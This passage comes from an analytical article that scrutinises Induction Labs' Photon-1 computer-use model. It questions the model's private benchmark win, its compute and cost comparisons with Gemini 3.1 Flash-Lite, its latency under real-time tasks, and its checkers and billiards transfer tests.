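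| Acting with and without a predicted screen | The value of predicting at run time |
| Tasks with and without the chatbot | How much ability comes from another model |

The first comparison, with an untrained network, may be a weak test of the pretraining. An untrained network might never succeed after such brief fine-tuning, which would leave reinforcement learning with no successes to reinforce and make almost any pretraining look impressive. A network of similar size pretrained on text and images would be a stronger baseline.

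The third would test the main commercial argument for the method. *mimic-video* (2025) reports that a robot policy learns from action data ten times as efficiently when it builds on a pretrained video model. A similar result for computer use would be stronger evidence for Induction Labs' method than a single high score.

### Experience that the model finds for itself

IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (November 2026) describes an Induction Labs experiment, which it credits to David Li. The model worked in a terminal, where a user types commands and receives text, so it was a different system from Photon-1. Li's method, intrinsic discovery, reached up to five times as many diverse states. The resulting data was used to train a world model of the terminal, with no human-supervised data in that stage.

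Researchers have long used this idea to address the weakness of random exploration. In 2018, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues built a simulated agent with one network that predicted the results of its actions and another that tracked where those predictions went wrong, so the agent could look for situations it didn't yet understand. Odyssey's *Introducing PROWL-1* describes a newer version, in which one agent searches for a world model's failures and a trainer uses them to teach the model.

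A model that explores for itself records all its own actions, which would solve Induction Labs' problem of missing labels. However, exploration doesn't teach the model what people want done. It could learn what thousands of commands do without learning which ones help someone prepare an invoice, and human recordings are much better for teaching that.

IBTimes UK reports that the trained model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark it hadn't trained on. The article's keywords name AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2, apparently a later version of part of AgentWorldBench. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduced the original to test whether a model's predicted responses match those of real environments. The model being tested receives the real history and the latest command, and *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) explains that it has to predict only the next response. A win on such a test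 means that the trained model predicts a terminal's output better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, but not necessarily that it completes tasks better.

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* also uses a more demanding test. An agent solves a task inside the world model, and the researchers then replay its commands in the real environment to see whether they work. This test would better measure whether Li's world model could train a useful agent.

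The article may be paid content, but the evidence is inconclusive. It has a reporter's byline and no sponsorship label beside the headline. Its page settings exclude it from Google News, which publishers sometimes do with sponsored material but also for other reasons. Induction Labs doesn't appear to have published its own account of the experiment, so the claims about it deserve less weight than those about Photon-1, which the company described in a technical write-up.

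## Computer-use score, training compute and running cost

According to Induction Labs, Photon-1 scores higher than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on a private benchmark of computer tasks after far less pretraining, and it costs about a third as much to run. The pretraining and running-cost comparisons both depend heavily on how the company calculated them.

### A private benchmark

Coverage of Photon-1 reports that it beat the other model on the benchmark but gives neither score. It also omits the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and how Induction Labs judged success. The company already had programs that checked results during reinforcement learning, so it may well have used similar ones for the benchmark.

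Without the scores, nobody outside the company can tell whether the lead is large or even reliable. Suppose the benchmark had 100 tasks, each model tried each task once, and both completed about half. Chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points. With 1,000 tasks, a gap that size would be strong evidence of a real difference.

Photon-1 may also have had an advantage if the benchmark ran on the virtual machines used for its reinforcement learning, since Flash-Lite is a general model that had presumably never trained on them. Flash-Lite's settings matter too. Willison (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*, notes that it has four thinking levels, which control how much it reasons before answering, but coverage doesn't include the level Induction Labs chose.

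Flash-Lite is also a modest baseline. Google designed it for low cost and launched it in preview in March 2026, nearly six months before Photon-1 came out. It costs one-eighth as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the larger model in the same series, according to Willison.

Coverage of the release doesn't include a score on OSWorld-Verified, the public benchmark on which VideoAgentTrek's agent completed 15.8 percent of tasks. Such a score would show how Photon-1 compares with other agents. The best agents are now far better than they were in 2025. In *Computer Using AI is Solved*, Furze (2026) judged in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had mostly solved computer use. Two years earlier, Anthropic's first version ran only inside a virtual computer with a few sandboxed applications. Furze is a consultant whose judgment rests on a few simple examples, so it is a user's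 impression and not a measurement. Still, a narrow win over Flash-Lite would leave Photon-1 far behind the models Furze describes.

### Checking the training compute

Pretraining Photon-1 took about 30,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA H200s, or about five days on a cluster of 256. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost $90,000. This excludes failed experiments, encoder development and all reinforcement learning, but it is still very little for a model with 106 billion parameters.

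Induction Labs reports that training took 4.4 × 10²² floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications) and that the processors ran at 40 percent of their theoretical maximum speed. An H200 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision usually used for training, so 30,000 H200-hours at 40 percent comes to 4.3 × 10²² operations. The figures agree, but this is weak evidence for any of them, because developers normally calculate the percentage from the number of operations and the training time.

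A common rule of thumb gives a separate estimate:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

C is the training computation, N the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. Passing a token through the network takes about two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Google doesn't publish either number for Flash-Lite. Induction Labs assumed 8 billion active parameters and 25 trillion tokens, and the rule turns these into exactly the 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs that the company reports for Gemini. Applying the same rule to Photon-1 gives a much lower total than the company's own:

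| | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | 6 · N · D | Induction Labs' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photon-1 | 5 billion | 552 billion | 1.7 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²² |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 8 billion (assumed) | 25 trillion (assumed) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemini divided by Photon-1 | 1.6 | 45 | 72 | 27 |

Induction Labs advertises a ratio of "at least 30", although its own numbers give 27. It justifies the higher figure by saying that its estimate for Gemini is conservative. The ratio would reach 30 if Gemini used only 10 percent more computation than estimated. The company also thinks Google probably trained Flash-Lite by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Counting part of the larger model's training would raise the ratio further.

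The comparison is also slightly unfair to Photon-1, because the company used the simple rule for Gemini and a fuller count for its own model. Using the simple rule for both gives a ratio of 72. If the assumptions about Gemini are right, the true ratio is probably between 27 and 72. But those assumptions matter far more than the choice of method. If Gemini had 4 billion active parameters instead of the assumed 8 billion, the ratio of 27 would fall to 14.

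Photon-1 took less compute to train mainly because it used less data. It trained on about one forty-fifth as many tokens as the estimate for Gemini Flash-Lite, while its active network is more than half as large. Flash-Lite's training also covered much more than computer use. It can write, program and answer questions by itself, while Photon-1 passes some of that work to a chatbot whose training isn't counted in the comparison. A specialised model pretrained on text and images, then tuned for computer use, would be a better comparison for judging how efficiently Photon-1 learns from video.

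### What could fill the gap

The rule of thumb leaves about 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs of Photon-1's total unexplained. Much of this is probably attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Its cost grows with the length of the context, and the rule ignores it. For each token, training spends roughly

6 · L · n · d

operations on attention, where L is the number of layers, n the context length and d the total width of the attention calculation in each layer. This version counts only the earlier tokens that each token can use.

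Coverage of Photon-1 doesn't give its dimensions. If it has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which are plausible for a model of its size, attention over a full 32K context would add 1.4 × 10²² FLOPs over the whole dataset, or about half the gap. Many developers use a simpler count that assumes every token attends to the entire context, including later tokens. That doubles the figure to 2.8 × 10²² FLOPs, which would account for the whole gap.

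The vision encoder probably accounts for less. If it has 300 million parameters and divides each 1,920 by 1,080 frame into about 8,100 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, running it once over all 575 million frames would take about 0.3 × 10²² FLOPs. Processing each frame together with the previous one would double that. Training the encoder would add more, though the reported total may not include that.

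Photon-1's large set of codes could also add to the training compute. If the model scores all 390,625 possible tokens separately, its last layer has 1.6 billion parameters at a width of 4,096. That would add about 0.5 × 10²² FLOPs, unless the 5 billion active parameters already include this layer. Predicting the eight numbers within each token separately instead would add almost no compute.

The higher total is therefore plausible. Using experts that need little computation doesn't reduce the computation needed for attention. With a small active network and a long context, attention can take as much computation as the parameters.

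### A cost compared with a price

Induction Labs says Photon-1 costs $0.11 per million tokens to run, compared with $0.36 for Flash-Lite. Both are averages that assume ten input tokens for every output token:

average = (10 × input price + output price) / 11

The $0.36 in the comparison is Google's list price, since the prices in SiliconANGLE's *Google launches speedy Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model in preview* (2026) produce exactly that figure. Photon-1's $0.11 is the price at which Induction Labs calculates it would break even on its own hardware. The last row of the table adds a leading model, with prices from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

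| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Output | Average at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon-1 (break-even cost) | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (list price) | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (list price) | 8.00 | 40.00 | 10.91 |

A list price normally includes a margin for profit, research and idle machines. If Google keeps 70 percent of Flash-Lite's $0.36 price as margin, the two models cost the same to run. Google doesn't publish its margin, so the claim that Photon-1 is three times cheaper to serve is unproven. Google's computer-use service was generally available through the Gemini API by November 2026, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini Computer Use Is Generally Available* (2026), while Induction Labs has no product for sale.

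Photon-1's running-cost figure doesn't include speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. This is often faster than generating tokens one at a time, so Induction Labs could probably use it to reduce its costs.

The break-even cost also depends on steady demand. At an assumed $3 an hour, a processor must generate about 1,400 output tokens per second to cover its cost if output sells for $0.60 per million tokens, ignoring income from input. One agent generating 200 tokens per second would use a seventh of that, so the company would have to run several agents on each processor at once. A startup with few customers might struggle to keep its machines that busy.

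### From tokens to tasks

Customers care about the cost of a finished task, and models differ widely in how many tokens they use. Photon-1 uses 960 tokens per frame and generates another 960 for the predicted screen before it acts. A conventional agent usually generates only its action and perhaps some reasoning.

Suppose each model rereads ten screens at every step. Assume that Flash-Lite uses 556 tokens per screen, the average for vision-language models implied by Standard Intelligence's figures, and writes 100 tokens per action. Assume that Photon-1 needs ten tokens for the action itself. A thousand steps would then cost:

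| | Photon-1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 9.6 million tokens, $0.58 | 5.6 million tokens, $1.39 |
| Output | 0.97 million tokens, $0.58 | 0.1 million tokens, $0.15 |
| Total | $1.16 | $1.54 |

Flash-Lite now costs a third more than Photon-1, instead of more than three times as much. In this example, Photon-1's ratio of input to output tokens is almost exactly the 10 to 1 that Induction Labs says it found in its computer-use tests. Flash-Lite's ratio is 56 to 1, which makes its average token cheaper because input tokens cost less than output tokens.

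The result depends on the assumptions. If Flash-Lite reasons at length and writes 1,000 tokens per step, its total rises to $2.89 and Photon-1 is again much cheaper. If both systems reuse their earlier computation, so that old screens cost nothing, Photon-1 costs $0.64 per thousand steps and Flash-Lite $0.29. Photon-1's main expense is then predicting new screens at every step.

Based on figures on si.inc, Standard Intelligence's FDM-1 needs about 10,000 tokens for a minute of video, compared with 57,600 for Photon-1. At the same price per token, processing that minute with Photon-1 would cost nearly six times as much.

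The number of steps and the success rate matter as well. If a step costs c, an attempt takes k steps on average and a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average cost of a success is

c · k / p

At the table's rates, an agent that takes 20 steps and succeeds half the time costs about 5 cents per success with Photon-1 and 6 cents with Flash-Lite. A difference in success rates could easily reverse that order. A person's time checking and repairing failed attempts will usually cost far more than the tokens. The $0.11 figure excludes charges for the chatbot that Photon-1 consults.

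### How delay affects today's agents

At an assumed 200 tokens per second, Photon-1 would take nearly five seconds to predict each screen, compared with the one-second target Induction Labs set in 2025.

In *Realtime-Bench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such delays matter. They built 30 web tasks and 20 games in which the screen keeps changing while the model thinks. In one web task the agent has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and in one game it steers a moving snake towards five apples. They tested 12 models, not including Photon-1, and ran each task three times.

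The evaluation used three clocks. With the wall clock, the task continues while the model computes, as it would in real life. With the paused clock, the task stops until the model acts. With the token clock, the task advances according to the number of tokens the model generates, so a fast server gives no advantage.

The delay greatly reduced the number of tasks the models completed. At high reasoning effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 percent of the tasks with the clock paused. With the wall clock running, Claude Opus 5 completed 14 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 24 percent. The table gives wall-clock results averaged over three runs, with the reasoning setting in brackets where the model has one.

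| Model | Seconds per decision | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 4.0 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (low) | 2.7 | 27.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (high) | 6.5 | 16.7 |
| GPT Realtime 2 (low) | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| Kimi K3 (high) | 7.2 | 6.7 |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 479*, gives GPT-6 Astra's pass rate as 36 percent, but that is the share of tasks it completed in all three runs. Its best single run reached 44 percent. Given the low scores, Furze's claim that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have mostly solved computer use is much more accurate for tasks where the screen doesn't change until the agent acts.

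The fastest model, Jev 1.13, chooses from a list of possible actions and still failed most tasks. It can't process screenshots, so the researchers gave it text descriptions and tested it only on the web tasks. GPT-6 Astra did best because it combined a moderate delay with much better decisions. Photon-1 would therefore need good decisions as well as quick responses to do well, and its win over Flash-Lite is little evidence of how good its decisions are under time pressure.

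In the games, people took an action every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. People completed 72.0 percent of the games, and the best agent completed 31.7 percent. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2 percent and people only 7.3 percent, although people could read the instructions beforehand for as long as they liked. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules. So an agent that takes several seconds per decision can still beat people at work that is mainly applying detailed instructions.

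### What predicting first would cost Photon-1

In the main experiments, the token clock moved the task forward by one second for every 64 tokens generated. If the 960 tokens of a predicted screen count like any others, Photon-1 would act roughly once every 15 seconds. In a game of Gomoku with ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 1,501 tokens before its first move and lost its turn after 12.5 seconds. Photon-1 would generate nearly two-thirds as many tokens before every click.

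This timing may understate Photon-1's speed, because its small active network could generate tokens much faster than 64 per second. It would need to generate about 970 tokens per second to act within one second, or about 360 to match Gemini 3.8 Flash's 2.7 seconds. The slower rate seems achievable with speculative decoding or a lightly loaded processor.

Running fewer agents on each processor would make every agent faster but raise the cost per token. Anthropic's prices show the same trade-off. Its optional fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast but costs $16 per million input tokens instead of $8. Induction Labs may therefore struggle to offer its lowest cost and shortest delay at the same time.

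On a changing screen, the prediction may also be out of date before it is finished. Photon-1 trained on frames sampled one second apart, so the next frame often shows the screen about a second later. If generating that frame takes five seconds, the agent would choose an action to reach a screen that should have appeared four seconds earlier. This delay matters in an auction, where somebody else may have bid in the meantime, but not in a spreadsheet, where nothing changes until the agent acts.

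Tang and colleagues found that more reasoning helped all six models they compared when the clock was paused, but the results were mixed when time counted. On the token clock, higher reasoning effort reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44 to 30 percent and raised Kimi K3's from 24 to 36 percent. The researchers recommend training models to think less when time is short. According to Induction Labs, Photon-1 predicts a full screen at every step, so it uses 960 tokens whether it is closing a dialog box or making a difficult choice.

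In ordinary office work, the delay would mostly just annoy the user. Renaming the file in the earlier example takes four actions, or about 20 seconds at five seconds each, and most people could do it themselves in less time. A user who leaves the agent to fill in 200 forms overnight would hardly notice the delay. Induction Labs could train Photon-1 to skip the prediction on routine steps, which would remove most of the delay and about half the cost per step in the example above.

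## Tests on checkers and billiards

Induction Labs pretrained Photon-1 only on video of computer screens, but also tested it on checkers and billiards to see whether predicting screen recordings helps a model learn something other than operating a desktop. This matters to the company's plans, since it says on its home page that it is building models that act on "computers and the real world".

For each test, the company fine-tuned Photon-1 on examples of the new activity and compared it with two other fine-tuned models.

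### The models in the comparison

One of the other models, which Induction Labs calls the vision encoder baseline, had the same architecture and size as Photon-1 but no video pretraining. The difference between their results therefore measures what that pretraining added. The baseline's name suggests that it used Photon-1's finished encoder. If so, the difference reflects only what Photon-1's main network learned by predicting frames.

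The other was Ling-flash-2.0, a language model from inclusionAI, the AI research arm of the Chinese fintech company Ant Group. Comparing it with Photon-1 tests whether screen video prepares a model for these tasks better than text does. Its size, listed in inclusionAI's model card *Ling-flash-2.0*, is close to Photon-1's.

| | Photon-1 | Same network without video pretraining | Ling-flash-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
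| Total parameters | 106 billion | 106 billion | 100 billion |
| Active parameters | 5 billion | 5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Pretraining | 552 billion tokens of screen video | None | More than 20 trillion tokens |

Ling-flash-2.0 was trained on at least 36 times as many tokens as Photon-1. Its pretraining took about 7.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, 44 times as many as Photon-1's, with both estimated by the 6 · N · D rule. If Photon-1 does better, more pretraining can't be the reason.

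It is unclear how Induction Labs fed images to the language model. The hosting company SiliconFlow's specification page, *Ling-flash-2.0*, lists image input as unsupported, so Induction Labs must have adapted either the model or the task. It could have added Photon-1's frame codes to the model's vocabulary and taught their meaning through fine-tuning. It could also have attached a component that turns each frame into the kind of vectors the model uses for words. In either case, the language model had to learn to read images during fine-tuning, while Photon-1 had already processed 575 million frames.

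### Predicting the board and choosing a move

The checkers test used 20,000 tournament games from version 2.0 of the Open Checkers Archive, which Hans L'Hoest and Jim Loy originally compiled. Photon-1 predicted the board better than both other models, a task Induction Labs calls world simulation, and also chose better moves. Coverage of the tests doesn't include scores for either result, so the size of Photon-1's lead is unknown.

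A short checkers opening shows how the two abilities differ. Checkers uses 32 squares of the board. In the usual notation, explained in Loy and Moiseyev's *Checkers*, Red starts on squares 1 to 12 and White on squares 21 to 32, and a move is written as its starting and finishing squares. Suppose Red opens with 11-15 and White replies with 22-18. Captures are compulsory and Red has only one, so Red's piece must jump from 15 to 22, capturing the piece on 18. A model that has learned the rules can predict the new board with near certainty.

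White must now capture in return, with either 25-18 or 26-17. The rules allow only these two next boards, but a model needs to know how people play to predict which is more likely. The score reflects both kinds of knowledge if Induction Labs asked the models to predict the next board without telling them the move, but only knowledge of the rules if it supplied the move. It is unclear which version the company used.

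Checkers is an unusually favorable case for the argument that Photon-1 has an implicit policy. Different moves almost always produce different boards, so predicting the next board also gives the probability of each move. Both players can see the whole position, and both want to win. Desktop recordings are harder to learn from because what happens on screen depends partly on keystrokes, knowledge and goals that the video doesn't show. Photon-1's success at checkers is therefore little evidence that it can handle this hidden information.

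Move quality could also mean two things. Induction Labs may have counted how often each model chose the tournament player's move, which would reward copying people's mistakes as well as their good moves. Or it may have used a strong checkers program to judge the moves. Late in a game, that judgement can be exact, because Chinook's *Endgame Databases*, built for a checkers program that challenged for the world championship, contain perfect information for every position with eight or fewer pieces. A developer could take positions that are winning with best play and count how often a model's move keeps the win. Outsiders could interpret that score without knowing how the other models did.

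A model could predict many opening moves by remembering them from the training games. The archive has only a little more than 20,000 games, so Induction Labs probably took both its training and test games from it. Many tournaments also draw the first two or three moves by lot (balloting), so the same early positions come up repeatedly. Memorisation would help all three models, but it could most help the one that learned to read the board fastest. Scoring only positions that don't appear in the training games would remove most of the problem.

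A complete game may also be too long for Photon-1. If fine-tuning used the same 32K context as pretraining, the model could receive only 34 boards, and many games are longer. Photon-1's code mainly describes changes between frames, so a piece that hasn't moved since the start might barely appear in the code for the latest 34 boards. Scores for early and late positions would show whether the model loses track of such pieces.

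### Predicting the motion of billiard balls

The billiards test used 10,000 games simulated at five frames per second. A physics engine, which calculates how the balls roll and collide, provided the correct answers. Nobody acts between shots, so the test mostly measures how well a model predicts the environment's response (P in the implicit-policy formula) rather than what a person will do (π, the human policy).

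Induction Labs reports the mean absolute error, which is the average size of a model's mistakes:

MAE = (1/N) · Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

Here yᵢ is a correct value, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction of it, and N is the number of predictions. The vertical bars mean that overestimates and underestimates count equally. Photon-1's error was 0.47, which is 59 percent lower than the language model Ling-flash-2.0's error of 1.15 and 67 percent lower than the error of 1.44 for the network without video pretraining.

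Gaps this large, over thousands of games, are unlikely to come from a lucky choice of test shots. They could still depend on how well the company tuned each model's training settings. For example, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) that suits Photon-1 may work poorly for a network that starts from random values.

Coverage of the test doesn't give a unit for the 0.47 figure, so we can't tell how good it is. The values are probably ball positions, since the company compared them with a physics engine. If the unit is the width of a ball, Photon-1 was off by about half a ball, or 2.7 centimetres for a standard pool ball, enough to make many successful shots miss. If the unit is a pixel, the error would be too small to see. The unit doesn't affect the ratios between the models.

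The error also depends on how far ahead the models had to predict. An error of 0.47 would be much more impressive at the end of a shot than one frame into it. At five frames per second, one frame is only a fifth of a second, whereas over a whole shot small mistakes grow with each collision. If two balls meet nearly head-on and the predicted contact point is off by one millimetre, the struck ball leaves at an angle about two degrees wrong and is about 3.5 centimetres out of place after rolling a metre.

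The average can also hide a few very large mistakes. Errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.28 average 0.47, but the last accounts for two-thirds of the total. In billiards, most balls are usually still, and a model can get those right by copying the previous frame. Induction Labs could report the error for moving balls separately and add two simple baselines, one that predicts no movement and one that moves each ball in a straight line at its current speed. If the straight-line baseline had an error close to 0.47, Photon-1 would have learned little about collisions.

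Photon-1's pretraining video had at most one frame per second, so the model had to adapt to changes on a much shorter timescale. Encoding the differences between frames may have helped, because the distance a ball moves between two frames gives its speed. But if all three models used the same encoder, they all had this advantage.

### Had Photon-1 already seen these games?

Induction Labs says Photon-1's pretraining did not include checkers or billiards. That is hard to guarantee for 2 million screen recordings, because people record themselves playing both games on computers, and a filter that looks for computer screens would normally keep those videos. It is unclear whether the company searched the dataset for them.

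Even a small share of checkers recordings could matter. If one recording in a thousand showed somebody playing checkers, at the average of 288 frames per recording, the model could have seen 576,000 frames of the game before fine-tuning began. That is more than half the size of the whole checkers set, which contains a million positions if a tournament game has about 50.

This worry is more serious for checkers than for billiards. Checkers players often think for several seconds between moves, so one frame per second is enough to capture nearly every position, and the filter for redundant frames would remove much of the waiting. The remaining frames are close to an ideal training set for checkers. A video of a pool game sampled at the same rate would miss most of the collisions.

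The most direct check would be to remove all such videos and pretrain the model again, for roughly another $90,000. A cheaper check would be to have a program generate variants of the games that few people have recorded, such as checkers in which pieces may also move sideways, or billiards on an L-shaped table. If Photon-1 kept its lead on these variants, earlier exposure could explain little of that lead.

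### Familiarity with the images

Photon-1 might also have won because it had already learned much about its own frame codes in pretraining. To predict that a ball will roll slightly to the left, for example, a model has to learn which of the 390,625 possible tokens represent a ball and how they change when it moves. The other two models had to learn the codes from the new games, along with the rules of checkers or the physics of billiards.

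The network without video pretraining had very little data to learn from. If each billiards game lasted 30 seconds, all 10,000 games would contain 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.3 percent of what Photon-1 processed in pretraining. With so little data, a network with 106 billion parameters that started from random values would probably do badly at almost any task. The untrained network's error of 1.44 shows that pretraining helped, but not that Photon-1 had learned physics from screen recordings.

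The language model's result suggests that part of the benefit of pretraining does not depend on video. Its error was 0.29 lower than that of the network without video pretraining, while Photon-1's was 0.97 lower. If the language model and Photon-1 are otherwise comparable, pretraining on another kind of data gave about 30 percent of the improvement that video gave. Perhaps any large pretrained network is better at finding patterns in a sequence, even when the sequence represents images.

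Familiarity with the codes could explain the checkers results too. Misreading one square can lead even a good player to choose an illegal or losing move, so Ling-flash-2.0 might have made poor moves because it misread the board. Induction Labs could check by giving it the games as text. The web page *PDN Downloads* offers many checkers games in Portable Draughts Notation, a standard text format similar to the one for chess. For billiards, the company could give the model each ball's coordinates. If the language model matched Photon-1 with text input, the image format would be the likely cause of its earlier losses.

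Text input would instead favor the language model, because it would no longer have to interpret an image. A model pretrained on both images and text would again be the fairer baseline. Ling-flash-2.0 also has a successor, Ling-3.0-flash, which has 124 billion parameters, 5.1 billion of them active, according to inclusionAI. That active size is even closer to Photon-1's.

As another control, Induction Labs could pretrain a copy of Photon-1 on the same screens in random order, to separate familiarity with images from knowledge of how things change. That copy would learn what screens look like in the code but have little chance to learn what usually comes next. If it predicted billiards as well as the original, the order of events in the recordings would have contributed almost nothing to the original's billiards predictions. Pretraining another copy on ordinary film would show whether screen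 recordings have any advantage over it.

The company could also vary the amount of fine-tuning by repeating the test with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 billiards games, which a simulator can easily produce. If the other models needed ten times as many games as Photon-1 to reach an error of 0.47, video pretraining would have cut the new data needed by 90 percent. If they never reached it, Photon-1 would probably have learned something that is hard to learn from the new games alone.

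### Two similar domains

Checkers and billiards look similar in diagrams, even though one is a game of strategy and the other depends on physics. Both show round pieces on a rectangular surface, seen from above against a plain background. Most of the picture stays the same from one frame to the next, as it does on a desktop. A model could therefore succeed at both with a fairly narrow skill at tracking small objects on a still background.

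Induction Labs also chose the two domains itself, and it is unclear whether it tried others. If it tested ten and reported only the best two, the results would be much weaker evidence of general learning. Good results on domains fixed in advance, including some where the company expected Photon-1 to fail, would be stronger evidence.

Video from a moving camera would be a harder test. Standard Intelligence reports that FDM-1, which learned from screen recordings with inferred action labels, can drive a real car. When a car turns, almost everything in the camera's view moves, so Photon-1's differential code would save very little space.
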